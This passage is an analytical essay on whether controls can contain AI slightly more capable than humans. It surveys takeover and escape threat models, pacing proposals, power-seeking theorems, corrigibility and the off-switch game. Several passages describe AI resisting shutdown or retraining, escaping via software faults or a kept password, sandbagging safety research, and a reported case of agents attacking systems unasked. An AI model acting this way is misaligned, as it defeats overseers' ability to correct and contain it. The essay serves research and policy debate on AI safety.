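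Barak and Edelman imagine two ways for a company to use AI in its strategy. An AI adviser might recommend selling a product at a loss to gain market share, and the directors could follow the reasoning and then track the market share. An AI chief executive might pursue a plan justified only by an enormous tree of possible moves and countermoves, and the directors would have to trust it blindly for years. They see little evidence that such plans beat simpler ones in the real world, and they doubt that sensible boards would accept them.

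A reader objected in a comment on the essay that an AI needs only one elaborate strategy that works, so Barak and Edelman would have to rule out all such strategies. This asks too much, since they claim only that their view is more likely true than false. But unpredictability may be less of an obstacle than they suggest. A sailor who can't forecast next month's weather can still cross the ocean faster than a rival by reading each day's wind a little better. Similarly, an AI could pursue a distant aim through many short-range decisions, revising its plan whenever something unexpected happened.

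An AI might get past a limit in hours or days, by finding a software fault or persuading one technician, and Barak and Edelman expect AI to be strongest at tasks of that length. Their argument shows more convincingly that an AI would struggle to run the world than that it would struggle to leave a server.

Barak and Edelman wrote in 2022, and AI agents now often finish software tasks that would take a skilled person a day or more. This progress is consistent with their argument about long-range planning, and the premise about unpredictability still stands. They expected AI to do well at short-term goals, which they define as goals where people can judge the finished product on its own merits, as they can with a program or a bridge design. A day is also very short compared with the years a corporate strategy takes.

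Their premises about training have held up less well. They noted that reinforcement learning, in which a system learns from rewards for its actions, had achieved little outside games and other simple settings, and argued that it might become exponentially harder as tasks got longer. If each step has a 5% chance of leading to a dead end, a system gets through 20 steps about 36% of the time and through 100 steps only about 0.6% of the time. The arithmetic is right, but the error rate can fall, and at 0.1% per step the system gets through 100 steps about 90% of the time. Developers now use reinforcement learning on tasks with many steps, and day-long work shows that the difficulty was not prohibitive at that length.

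Barak and Edelman relied on short training objectives to keep long-term goals from emerging. In their example, an AI programmer writes the tests for its own future work. It could write a faulty test now, accept a low reward, and collect easy rewards later. They argue that it would have no reason to, because its training rewarded each task separately. That is still a good argument about a system trained this way, but it is much less reassuring about one trained on long projects, where an early decision affects the reward at the end.

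### People with AI on their side

All three arguments compare AI with people who also have AI. Barak and Edelman imagine a firm with a human chief executive and AI engineers competing against a firm run entirely by AI. They argue that a takeover would be possible only if, in several key fields, the *only* powerful systems were those with long-term goals. Otherwise people could use AI without such goals to find faults in their own software, or to write programs with mathematical proofs of security, and a scheming system would face defenders nearly as capable as itself.

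Grace makes the same point with art. An AI agent that made pictures would have been much faster than an artist in 2015, but hardly faster than one in late 2022, when artists had AI tools. She expects agents to keep some advantages, because they can consider the final goal in every choice and don't have to stop to pick up a tool. Someone who can multiply large numbers in their head will do so more often than someone who has to find a calculator. For a single large decision, such as buying a house, the time spent finding the calculator hardly matters. Agents should therefore have a larger advantage over people with tools in fast exchanges than in slow, important work.

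Narayanan and Kapoor go further, arguing that people who can use AI are never less intelligent than the AI itself, in any useful sense of the word. *AI is Not Normal Technology* objects that this is true by definition, because every improvement in AI counts as an improvement in the human team. In chess, the human partner eventually had nothing to add. Narayanan and Kapoor attribute this to speed, which they consider irrelevant in most fields. The essay answers with the example of predicting protein structures, a task without time pressure, where human methods levelled off at about 40% accuracy and the AI system AlphaFold reached about 90%.

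Comparing the system with assisted humans is still the right way to judge limits, provided the assistants are on the humans' side. A company might check its new system with last year's model, which is weaker but has a longer record. It could also use a second copy of the new system, which is just as capable but may have the same hidden aims. If people can't trust the second copy, what matters is how far the new system is ahead of the staff and the old model together.

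That lead might also stay small because some tasks have very little room for improvement above human performance, which Grace calls "headroom". If forks are already 95% as good as they can be, nobody can design one that is twice as good. Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI won't meaningfully outperform trained people at forecasting events such as elections, or at persuading people to act against their own interests, because people are already close to the limit in both.

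The AI Futures Project sees no reason for the limit on forecasting ability to be at the human level. An observer in 1980 might have thought that no one could forecast better than professional pundits, but researchers later found amateurs who did, and then teams who did better still. The project concedes that forecasting may be closer to its limit than most fields. *AI is Not Normal Technology* cites an estimate that language models had passed the median member of the public, were about 20% behind the best human forecasters, and would match them by mid-2027. Matching them would not refute the prediction that AI will not pull well ahead.

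Grace makes an exception for competition. When two sides compete, doing better keeps helping for as long as the opponent keeps trying. Overseeing an unwilling AI would be a competition, so a low ceiling on how well anyone can forecast elections is weak evidence about how far ahead of its overseers a system could get at hiding things from them.

### A formula for the value of a small lead

None of this measures how much a small lead would help. *AI Governance Should Prioritize Control and Knowledge Boundaries Over Limiting Intelligence* (Luuk, 2026) partly addresses this with a formula for how much faster a more intelligent agent would make discoveries. Luuk works in research at the drug company Pfizer, and the model resembles drug discovery, where most ideas fail and every test takes time.

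An agent faces a pool of untested ideas. A share r of them are productive, meaning that a test would show they improve what the agent can do. Intelligence is a number β between 0 and 1. With probability β, the agent picks the best productive idea in the pool. Otherwise it picks at random and finds a productive one with probability r. Its overall chance of picking a productive idea is therefore

π(β) = β + (1 − β)r.

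Each test takes the same time whoever chooses it. If one agent has intelligence β₁ and another has a lower intelligence β₂, the first finds its next productive idea faster by a factor of

M = [β₁ + (1 − β₁)r] / [β₂ + (1 − β₂)r].

If every idea is productive, r and M are both 1, because even a random choice succeeds. As productive ideas become rarer, M rises towards β₁/β₂ but never exceeds it.

Now suppose the margin is small, with β₂ = 0.50 for the best humans and β₁ = 0.55 for the AI, and one idea in ten is productive. The AI picks a productive idea 59.5% of the time and the humans 55% of the time, so M is about 1.08. To find ten productive ideas, the AI needs about 16.8 tests on average and the humans about 18.2. However rare productive ideas become, the AI is never more than 10% faster.

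A fixed delay reduces the lead further. If both sides also have to wait for authorisations that take as long as 20 tests, the totals become 36.8 and 38.2, and the AI's lead falls to about 4%.

The lead can be much larger in fields where people have little idea what will work. If the humans have β₂ = 0.01, the AI has β₁ = 0.02 and one idea in a thousand is productive, the one-point difference makes the AI about 1.9 times as fast. If the humans had no insight at all, β₂ would be zero and the cap would disappear. Luuk's formula therefore supports this section's case only where the best humans are already fairly good at choosing what to try. This is consistent with Grace's example of the mathematics problem that nobody can solve.

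### What happened in the simulations

Luuk tested the formula in simulations with much larger gaps. The agents worked through 100 possible discoveries, some of which they could test only after confirming others. A discovery's value could depend on which others the agent had already made, and most scenarios included useless ideas as distractions. Luuk ran each scenario 100 times and measured how long an agent took to make every gain it could find.

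The main comparison is between a "regular" agent with β = 0.1 and a "superintelligent" one with β = 0.9, a ninefold difference. In the scenarios with authorisations, ten discoveries on which many others depended took 20 times as long to test in digital work and five times as long in physical work. A physical test took 100 times as long as a digital one.

| Scenario | Regular agent's time | Superintelligent agent's time | Speed-up |
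|---|---|---|---|
| Most knowledge already available, no useless ideas added | 22.0 | 12.2 | 1.8 |
| Most knowledge already available, three useless ideas for each real one | 97.8 | 13.1 | 7.5 |
| Digital work | 90.3 | 10.5 | 8.6 |
| Digital work with authorisations | 146 | 51.5 | 2.8 |
| Physical work | 8,753 | 979 | 8.9 |
| Physical work with authorisations | 10,093 | 1,846 | 5.5 |

Authorisations cut the superintelligent agent's speed-up over the regular agent in digital work from 8.6 times to 2.8 times. They made the superintelligent agent take 4.9 times as long, and the regular agent only 1.6 times as long. The superintelligent agent had wasted very little time on useless ideas, so waiting for authorisation made up most of its total time. It also put off the slow steps while quicker ones remained, and then had to do them all at the end.

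Luuk concludes that authorisations slow the more intelligent agent disproportionately. In absolute terms, though, they delayed it by about 41 time units and the regular agent by about 56, and the more intelligent agent still finished well ahead. The 41 units would help people who needed time to notice a problem and respond, but people racing the system to the same discovery would still lose.

The authorisations in the simulation are also simpler than real ones. An agent that waits long enough always gets authorisation, whereas a real official can refuse. Agents also can't persuade anyone to hurry, which a real AI system might be able to do.

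### Where the model is weakest

In Luuk's model, intelligence helps an agent choose tests but never makes them quicker. A better scientist might also design one experiment that settles five questions, or find a quick substitute for a slow one. If the AI with the 8% lead also made its tests 30% quicker, it would be about 1.55 times as fast as the humans, well above the supposed cap of 1.1. Luuk calls this fixed test time the model's "strongest structural commitment". He argues that people must first test any new method with the old, slow ones. This is true of a method's first use, but he accepts that later tests could be much faster and that the simulation leaves this out.

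Luuk's wider framework favours control even more strongly. It scores intelligence (I), useful knowledge (K) and control (C) from 0 to 1, where control means the actions an agent can actually carry out, and adds up their contributions to its impact as

IKC + KC + C.

This equals C(1 + K + IK), so an agent with no control has no impact, and doubling its control doubles its impact. Raising intelligence from 0 to 1 while K and C stay fixed increases impact by at most half. The priority of control over intelligence is therefore built into the formula, so the formula can't be evidence for it. Luuk presents the formula as an accounting device rather than a measured law. It is useful for identifying which of the three a proposed limit would reduce, but an intelligent agent may be able to increase its own knowledge and control.

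How easily an AI system could turn a small edge in intelligence into power depends on what it is trying to achieve. If it has to invent a new physical technology, slow experiments hold it back. If a dangerous machine already exists and a single authorisation is enough to operate it, the system may need to discover very little, and safety depends almost entirely on how good that authorisation is. People are least protected when the work is purely digital, because tests are quick and the system may be able to act as soon as it gains access. Luuk gives the example of financial transfers at machine speed, and recommends requiring physical keys and approval from several people for critical actions. He also expects companies to resist these requirements, because they slow the business down.

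An opponent could reply that every sufficiently complex system contains a flaw that leads to critical authority, and that a superintelligence would find it. Luuk accepts that if this were true, limits on control would ultimately be futile and only alignment would be left. But he denies that it follows from superintelligence. The AI would have to find the flaw, get the information and access needed to exploit it, and act before anyone responded, and each of these depends on how people built the particular system it was attacking. A slightly superhuman AI would have to do all of this with a smaller advantage. It might still succeed against a badly defended company, and a company could not tell from the value of β whether its own defenses were that bad.

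## The case that limits can hold for a time

Only the last premise of MIRI's argument requires AI to be far more capable than humans, and the AI Futures Project accepts that ordinary controls suit AI close to human level. Some people therefore expect limits to hold for systems at human level and somewhat above it, then fail as the gap grows. They think developers should use the time before then to make AI systems trustworthy, so that people no longer depend on the limits when the limits fail.

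A limit that only has to hold for a time can be much weaker than one that has to hold permanently. A lock that takes a burglar a year to open is good enough if the owner needs six months to move the valuables. The engineers in charge of a slightly superhuman system could restrict it to a few accounts, have it look for flaws in their training methods, and use what it finds to train a more trustworthy successor. But they have to notice when the limits are about to fail, get useful safety work done before then, and be able to stop if the work isn't finished.

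### Whether safety work can finish in time

AI can speed up safety research, but it also speeds up the research that makes AI more capable. Suppose the limits will hold until the AI's margin over the best humans has grown by a certain amount. If humans did all the research, that growth would take 24 months and making AI trustworthy would take 30, so the safety work would finish six months late. If AI doubled the speed of both, they would take 12 and 15 months, and the safety work would still be late. If developers instead kept capability research at its old pace while safety research ran at double speed, the safety work would finish nine months early. Nobody knows the real figures, but this is the basic reason for wanting to slow capability research and not safety research.

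It is harder to notice when limits have stopped holding than to measure a system's capability. In *The Adolescence of Technology* (January 2026), Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, argues that hidden flaws from training are especially likely to appear as AI goes from less powerful than humans to more powerful. The range of things a system could do, including hiding its actions, grows sharply at that point. A year of good behaviour from one system may therefore be weak evidence of how its successor will behave. Tests before release are also less reliable than they look. Anthropic found that its model Claude Sonnet 4.5 could recognise some of them as tests.

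Companies have tried to define some warning signs in advance. Anthropic's safety policy has a threshold for AI-accelerated progress, which the company meets if it either observes the speed-up or expects it. Anthropic stated in a securities filing on 10 November 2026 that it had met the threshold. It based this on its overall rate of progress and what it expected from future models, rather than on what it had observed in current ones. Days earlier, the independent evaluator METR had estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks.

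Acting on expectations makes sense, since a warning is useless once the limits have failed. But this threshold concerns the pace of research, so people can infer from it that the interval is getting shorter, not when it will end.

### From transparency to a slower pace

Amodei does not expect limits alone to contain the "powerful AI" he describes in the January essay. It would be smarter than a Nobel Prize winner in most relevant fields and run as millions of copies at 10 to 100 times human speed. He grants that it would have a fairly good chance of taking over the world if it chose to. He wanted companies, before such AI arrived, to get better at shaping models' character, examining their internals and monitoring them for problems in use. At the time, though, he favoured only light legislation, mainly requiring companies to disclose their safety practices, with stricter rules to follow if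 stronger evidence of danger appeared.

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to support an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. The signatories were asking for the means to slow down, which is a more modest request than a slowdown.

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) explained that he had decided by September that a slowdown was necessary, both because AI was increasingly helping to build the next generation of AI and because a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack. According to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies: One Year Closer* (Yudkowsky, Soares and Sabien, 2026), agents first broke loose inside OpenAI in May, but the company did not disclose the problem until the end of July, and then only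 partly. Such delays matter if we are relying on governments to step in when warning signs appear.

The September essay also explains why the interval is valuable. Amodei believes an extra year or two before AI reaches critical levels of capability could greatly reduce the risk, if developers used the time for alignment. He thinks a pause in 2023 would have made little sense, because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous AI. He compares learning from them to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. But current models are capable enough to go wrong in ways researchers can learn from.

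*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published at the end of November, outlined a law to gain some of that time. It would require risk assessments, outside testing, and independent evaluators inside the companies with roughly the same access as an employee. The government could block a company from training or releasing a model that posed an unacceptable risk. Companies would also have to wait, initially for perhaps 60 to 90 days, before using a much more capable model to help build the next one. An agency could lengthen the wait substantially.

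*Delaying Internal Deployments Until After X Days of Safety Testing* (annawang, 2026), a LessWrong post, proposes a similar wait that starts at 10 days and might rise to 90. During the wait, developers could use the new model only for safety testing. The wait should probably lengthen over time, because more capable models will have problems that take longer to surface, such as those that appear only in long projects or among many copies working together. Developers could keep training the model during the wait, because a ban on training would give them a reason to submit fewer versions for testing.

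Anthropic is trying a much shorter version of this without waiting for a law. For 14 days after training a model that advances the frontier, it will not use that model for research on making future models more capable. It calls this an experiment, and The Straits Times reported in *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026) that the wait could get longer. Anthropic has also delayed training its next model by six weeks.

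### How much time a wait would buy

*A 60-day waiting period would delay ASI by only 126 days* (Gould and Bostock, 2026) tests the proposal in the AI Futures Project's model of AI progress. In that model, a 14-day wait delayed superintelligence by 37 days. The delays are short because researchers keep using the best AI they are already allowed to use, which is only slightly behind the new one.

*Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"* (Lifland, 2026) gives the AI Futures Project's own estimates for earlier milestones. Waiting 60 to 90 days would delay the full automation of AI research by about two months, and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by three and a half to five months. Both figures are medians with wide uncertainty. The six-week training delay would hold back dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, an estimate Lifland considers slightly low.

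These results fall well short of the year or two that Amodei hoped for. In Gould and Bostock's 60-day case, each day of waiting adds about 2.1 days of delay. At that rate, a year's delay would require a wait of nearly six months after every new AI model. The agency in Amodei's proposal might be able to impose a wait that long, so the idea could still work, but the opening figures would not be enough. These estimates all come from one model of how AI speeds up research, and they would change if that model were wrong.

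In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, published on the same day as Amodei's essay, Sam Altman and Greg Brockman call for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. Companies would have to show that their safeguards were sufficient before passing each new level. Altman and Brockman warn that even with perfect alignment, "something vastly beyond our understanding may also be beyond our control" (quoted in VandeHei and Allen, 2026, *Top AI builders are telling us plainly*).

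This is close to the purest form of the middle view, because it would keep AI within the range where limits might hold. However, the limits would be "evolving". In *People must remain in control of the future*, a commentary on the proposal, Downes (2026) calls that word a fancy way of saying that there are no limits. This criticism is too harsh if an independent party decides when a limit may move. But it is hard to enforce a maximum margin that nobody can yet measure, and the maximum would be much higher if "people" meant institutions rather than individuals.

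### Regulatory capture

David Sacks, who co-chairs the US president's science and technology council, thinks these proposals go too far. In September, CBS News' *It's up to AI developers to ensure their tech is safe* quoted him on the alarm about AI: "I think this is becoming a panic". Constantin (2026), in *Trump's former AI czar tells Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down*, reported his view that worried companies could slow down by themselves, and that product liability should discipline the industry rather than a system of government approval doing so.

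Sacks called the November plan "regulatory capture", meaning that large companies would use regulation to keep out smaller rivals. According to VandeHei and Allen, his reason was that assessments and audits are fixed costs, which a big laboratory with one family of models can afford but businesses that build many small custom models cannot.

The state transparency laws that Anthropic supported in California and New York exempt smaller companies that are unlikely to produce frontier models, and Amodei's proposed waiting period would apply only to models with significantly greater capabilities. A firm adapting a small model to process invoices would not have to wait. But safety advocates also worry about smaller models that anyone can download and strip of their safeguards, which these rules may not cover.

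Liability is a limited substitute. The prospect of damages can make a company careful only up to the amount it could pay, and a court cannot restore control of a system after people have lost it. If companies slow down voluntarily, each is still afraid of losing to the others.

The political scientist Dave Karpf shares Sacks's suspicion of the companies but draws a different conclusion. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, and asks why the industry should police itself when Amodei's own company is winning the race. Amodei also wants binding law, but so far there is none. The companies signed a voluntary accord at the White House in September, and VandeHei and Allen found that eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay there was still no new law and no real enforcement. Amodei's *Policy on the AI Exponential* compares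 the slowness of political institutions to that of Treebeard, the tree in *The Lord of the Rings* who needs a full day to say hello.

### Slowing down or stopping

Other critics accept that the interval exists but think developers are about to waste it. Lifland believes making superintelligence safe with high confidence will take many years of slowdown, far longer than America's lead over China, so it probably requires an international agreement. He wants a pause in AI research as soon as possible, to gain time and show China that the offer is serious. Mowshowitz (2026) reported in *Quickly, There's No Time* that the alignment researcher Paul Christiano also wants a pause until alignment and security are much better, and thinks AI could take over within 6 to 12 months.

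Amodei replies that stopping is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build powerful AI first, people would lose its benefits, and he believes safe AI is possible. He writes that if Anthropic ever came to believe otherwise, "we would stop". Under Lifland's plan, if negotiations failed and China raced ahead regardless, America could resume development as slowly as it could without losing. That plan is more demanding than Amodei's, but it does not require letting China win.

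The mathematician Olle Häggström compares Dario Amodei to a driver going 90 km/h through thick fog near the Grand Canyon who proposes slowing to 50. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), Häggström changes the proposed speed to 85 km/h. Even if six more generations of models remained before the point of no return, and all progress stopped during the waits, a 14-day wait for each generation would add only 84 days.

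Developers' ability to foresee dangers matters more to this argument than their speed. Slowing down helps if they can detect a danger in time to stop. Amodei thinks that current models give researchers a good view of what can go wrong, but he also expects some flaws to appear only once AI has passed human ability. If he is right, some dangers will stay hidden until then, however slowly developers proceed.

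### Pressure to continue

Developers might also see that a system is nearing the point where limits fail and keep training it. The alignment researcher Jeremy Gillen argued in 2025 that they will continue until the system seems to succeed, even as it looks more able to escape. Suppose a company's first system is easy to contain but too weak to do useful safety research. The company trains a stronger one, which is still not quite good enough, and then another. It stops when the research looks good, but by then the limits may no longer hold.

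The best reply is to take the decision away from the company. Evaluators with inside access could report that a system had become too dangerous, and a government could forbid the next round of training. Until such a law exists, the decision rests with the people under pressure. They have shown some restraint, as in Anthropic's six-week delay. But VandeHei and Allen also report that many employees at OpenAI and Anthropic believe their strongest internal models can no longer be released safely, and that some want to stop training new ones. Amodei's promise to stop applies if Anthropic concludes that safe AI is impossible, and a company can keep training for a long time while it believes the next attempt will work.

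Yudkowsky and Soares reject the plan of having AI solve alignment. They argue that a system able to work out how to make superintelligence safe would be capable enough to be dangerous, so people would have to trust it before it had done the work meant to justify that trust. Good's condition that the first ultraintelligent machine be docile raised the same difficulty.

Someone who holds the middle view can answer that people don't need to trust the system during the interval if they can contain it, and that researchers can divide the work so that no single system has to solve the whole problem. This answer is sound if useful safety research requires less ability than escaping does, and if people can tell good research from bad, which is also in dispute. Even then, containment wouldn't stop a system from deliberately doing the work badly while staying within every limit.

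## The case that limits hold only if the system does not want to break them

Some researchers think that whether an AI system stays within limits depends more on its aims than on how far its abilities exceed those of humans. On their view, a system that accepts correction will stay within limits even if it is far more capable than the people who set them, but even a less capable system will keep testing the limits if it doesn't accept correction.

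Suppose a company runs two equally able systems, and each finds an administrator's password that an engineer left in a file. One reports it and the other keeps it to use later. The restriction on access failed in both cases, but only the second failure is dangerous. In the earlier formula for repeated attempts, a system's ability changes the odds that each attempt succeeds, but its aims determine whether it makes any attempts.

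Researchers call a system corrigible if it accepts correction. Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues gave the usual definition in 2015, and *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020), a survey of research directions, quotes it. A corrigible system "cooperates with what its creators regard as a corrective intervention", even though rational agents have default incentives to resist. Researchers disagree about how strong those incentives are, and nobody has yet found a fully satisfactory way to remove them.

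### Why many aims could lead to resistance

*The Basic AI Drives* (Omohundro, 2007) argues that sufficiently advanced AI systems of any design will tend to protect themselves, guard their goals and acquire resources, "unless explicitly counteracted". *AGI-08 Talk* (Omohundro, 2009) gives the example of a robot built to play chess. It can't play chess once it is switched off, so shutdown is a very bad outcome by its own standard, even if it has no fear of death. More computers would help it play better, so it also has a reason to take them from their owners. Omohundro expected such a system to treat barriers as "problems to solve".

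This assumes that the robot has consistent preferences and chooses whatever satisfies them best. Omohundro expected self-improving systems to remove inconsistencies in their preferences because these can waste time and energy. For example, someone who prefers Memphis to New York, New York to Chicago, and Chicago to Memphis could travel in circles forever. But a system only slightly more capable than people might keep inconsistent preferences for a long time, as people do.

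In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (2019), Turner, Smith and colleagues turned the argument into a theorem. Their agent moves between a finite number of states, and a reward function gives each state a number. An optimal policy is a way of choosing actions that earns the most reward over time. Shutdown is a state the agent can never leave.

Suppose the agent can settle permanently in any of 100 states, one of which is shutdown, and cares only about its average reward in the long run. Take any 100 different rewards and assign them to the states in every possible order. Shutdown gets the highest reward in exactly 1% of these assignments, so an optimal agent avoids it in the other 99%. The general proof swaps rewards in a similar way to show that if one part of the environment contains a copy of everything available in another part, and more besides, most ways of assigning the rewards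 favour the larger part.

Turner and colleagues define power as, roughly, how well an agent could do from a given state, averaged over many reward functions. If each state's reward is a random number between 0 and 1, an agent stuck in one state has a power of 1/2. An agent that can move between two states and stay in either has a power of 2/3, because that is the average of the higher of two random numbers. In Pac-Man, a player who walks into a ghost is stuck on the "game over" screen, while a player who avoids it can still reach thousands of other outcomes. Staying alive is therefore better under most reward functions, even though most of them have nothing to do with the game's score.

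The theorem applies to optimal agents in finite environments that they can fully observe, and the result about shutdown also assumes that they maximise their average reward over the long run. Real systems rarely behave optimally. Turner and colleagues expected their main conclusions to apply more widely, but they only conjectured that optimal agents would accumulate resources at other agents' expense. *The Veto Variable* (2026), a paper on human override of AI, reports that Krakovna and Kramar extended the analysis in 2023 to agents that learn a goal in training, and argued that these agents are likely to avoid shutdown in a new situation. It also notes, however, that Turner has since warned against treating reward as what a trained system tries to maximise.

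The theorem does not require the agent to be better than people at anything. An optimal Pac-Man player, for example, avoids the ghosts but poses no danger to people. If the argument applies to real AI systems, they could have a motive to resist shutdown long before they were able to, and being slightly more capable than the best humans would matter only by giving them more ways to act on that motive.

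### What the critics dispute

The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow objects that something can be useful without being worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help Gallow achieve many aims, but trying to become one would take too much time and probably fail. Likewise, an agent that wants only to deliver a quart of milk as soon as possible would deliver it later if it stopped to gather resources.

In *Instrumental Divergence*, Gallow uses decision theory to work out what a superintelligent agent with random desires would tend to choose. Gallow finds that the agent would somewhat favour actions that leave less to chance, actions that allow more choices later, and, in many decisions, actions that preserve its present desires. Gallow finds no general bias towards survival or acquiring resources.

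Gallow uses a game of Russian roulette to show that keeping options open is different from staying alive. The agent can take a safe option that ends the game, or play a round with a one-in-six chance of dying. If it survives, it faces the same choice again. Random desires tend to favour playing, because playing can lead to more choices. This counts against a general drive to survive, but it gives engineers little reason to expect that a system would accept being shut down. Shutdown leaves the system no further choices, so a bias towards more choices would favour avoiding it.

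The bias towards preserving desires matters more for limits. Suppose an agent will soon choose between outcomes A and B, but can first let engineers change its desires so that it will choose A. It could end up with A and its old desires, B and its old desires, or A and its new desires. If it is equally likely to prefer each of the three, it refuses the change two times out of three. Gallow accepts that such an agent may be unlikely to let people shut it down in order to change its desires. This is a large concession, because engineers usually switch off a faulty system to fix it.

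Southan, Ward and Semler argue in *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* that rationality doesn't require an agent to preserve its goals, because an agent that has dropped a goal isn't failing to pursue any goal it still has. This is true after the change, but the agent decides whether to change while it still has the goal. Most parents would refuse a pill that made them stop caring about their children, because they care about them now. An AI system that judged its future by its present goals could refuse retraining for the same reason.

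In *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), Thorstad argues that even agents that seek power may not seek enough of it to cause a catastrophe. Money would help him achieve many goals, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also cares about other people and the law. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne make a similar point about countries, which seek power without trying to destroy every rival.

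These are good objections to the claim that AI would disempower humanity, but they are less reassuring about ordinary limits. An AI system could break one of those for a small gain, just as a clerk who would never rob a bank might still borrow a colleague's password to finish a report on time.

Thorstad also objects that the theorem counts reward functions as if nobody had chosen between them. Someone who meets an old lady could help her, insult her, mug her or murder her. Most ways of reassigning moral values to these acts would favour harming her, but this doesn't help us predict what a decent person will do. Developers try to choose good aims, so we need to know which aims their training produces. MIRI expects it to produce the wrong ones, but that is a separate argument, and the theorem doesn't support it.

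Thorstad's "Dreamland" example illustrates the weakness of counting states. Suppose developers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, where the agent counts sheep and can never leave. If the network is large enough, the theorem implies that most reward functions favour entering it. If a sophisticated agent would recognise that Dreamland is much like shutdown, counting states is a poor guide to its behaviour. If it wouldn't, developers have an easy way to make it safe.

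The objections do little to weaken Omohundro's chess robot example. A system that has a fixed long-term aim and doesn't care whether people can correct it has a reason to avoid shutdown. The theorems can't show how likely training is to produce such a system.

### The off-switch game

One way to remove this reason is to make the system unsure of what people want. *The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) studies a robot that tries to do what is best for a human but doesn't know exactly what that is. The robot is considering an action. It can take the action and bypass the off switch, switch itself off, or propose the action and wait for the human to allow it or switch the robot off.

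Suppose the action is worth +10 to the human with probability 0.6 and −10 with probability 0.4. Going ahead is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2 on average, and switching off is worth 0. If the robot waits, the human judges the action correctly with probability q. The human then allows a good action with probability q and a bad one with probability 1 − q, so waiting is worth

0.6 × 10q − 0.4 × 10(1 − q) = 10q − 4.

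If the human judges perfectly, the expected value of waiting is 6, three times the value of going ahead. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that a robot never loses by deferring to a perfectly rational human, and that it gains whenever it thinks the action could be either good or bad. Waiting is less valuable when the human judges correctly only with probability q. Its expected value is then 10q − 4, which is more than the 2 from going ahead only if q exceeds 0.6.

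If the robot is 95% sure that the action is good, going ahead is worth 9 and waiting is worth 10q − 0.5, so waiting is better only if q exceeds 0.95. When a good action gains as much as a bad one loses, a robot that favours the action should defer only if the human is more likely to be right about it than the robot is. A system that defers only because humans judge well therefore loses its reason to defer as its judgment becomes better than theirs.

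The system could still take advice. If it is 95% sure that an action is right and a human who is right 90% of the time tries to stop it, its confidence should fall to about 68%. That is still high enough to make going ahead worthwhile, so the human can influence the system but cannot switch it off.

However, when the robot's margin over the human is small, it has little to gain by bypassing the switch. If the robot is 95% sure and the human is right 94% of the time, going ahead is worth 9 and waiting is worth 8.9. Suppose people would respond to a failed bypass by shutting the robot down for good, leaving it with nothing. An attempt would then be worthwhile only if the chance of failure were below about 1.1%. If the human were right only 70% of the time, the robot could accept a chance of failure of up to about 28%. Barriers and monitoring can therefore provide much of the protection while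 the margin is small, even against a system that would rather use its own judgement.

Unequal stakes also give a robot more reason to defer. If the bad outcome has a value of -100 instead of -10, a robot that is 95% sure should defer to anyone who is right more than about 66% of the time. A system that gives great weight to possible disasters would therefore defer to people whose judgement is considerably worse than its own. But it would still stop deferring if their judgement became bad enough, and sometimes we would want it to. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't let the toddler switch it off.

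They also consider a human who makes most mistakes when little is at stake. If the robot's estimate of the action's value follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the advantage of waiting over the robot's best alternative is

Δ = σ²E[π′] − |μ|Pr(C).

Here E[π′] measures how strongly the human's decision responds to the action's true value, and Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The robot has more reason to wait when it is less certain and the human is more discerning.

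In simulations, the robot was most useful when its uncertainty matched the evidence, so developers can't solve the problem by making the system as uncertain as possible. Extra uncertainty did more damage when the robot had more actions to choose from. But an overconfident system would resist correction even if it were less capable than people. The model also assumes that the robot can learn what the human wants only from the human's decision. If it could learn this elsewhere, it might disable the switch, find out what the human wants, and then decide what to do.

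### What humans still know better

People may remain good judges of what they want long after AI systems surpass them at engineering. A system could be the best architect in the world and still not know that a family would hate living in the house it designed, so q stays high and the system has a good reason to ask them. But q doesn't stay high for every decision, because people also have to foresee an action's consequences, and the family can reject an ugly kitchen more reliably than a beam that will fail in ten years.

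*The Oversight Game* (Overman and Bayati, 2025) extends the off-switch game to repeated decisions. At each step, an AI agent chooses whether to act or ask, and a human chooses whether to trust or oversee it. In one simulation, the agent's original route across a grid ran through lava. The human knew nothing about the agent's destination and corrected the agent only by picking a random move that avoided the lava. The agent still learned to ask for help near the lava and reached its goal without entering the lava.

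The human in this simulation only needed to recognise danger, not to be good at the agent's task. That is encouraging for people overseeing a slightly more capable system. But Overman and Bayati designed the rewards so that the agent and the human both benefited from avoiding danger, and the human could always recognise lava. A more capable system's most dangerous actions may be much harder to recognise.

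### When the system misunderstands what people want

The off-switch game also assumes that the robot correctly understands how its actions could affect the human. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) shows what can happen if it doesn't. The game is based on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning (CIRL), a framework in which a machine learns what people value by observing them.

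In Carey's example, there is a 10% chance that the programmers got a plus or minus sign wrong. If they did, and the human has a particular one of two equally likely sets of preferences, the system mistakes a loss of 50 for a gain of 54. This happens in 5% of cases, so the average loss across all cases is 2.5, which is more than the most the system could earn. An off switch doesn't help, because the faulty formula rates the action as good whichever preferences the human has. An order to stop therefore gives the system no reason to change its decision.

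If the programmers instead build the system so that it always obeys the switch, the human can get an average value of 0.9. But the losses return if the system can avoid the situations where the switch works. Carey argues that an off switch is for when everything else has gone wrong, so it shouldn't depend on the rest of the system being right. Carey wants a small shutdown module that engineers can verify separately, in a system with no incentive to remove or ignore it.

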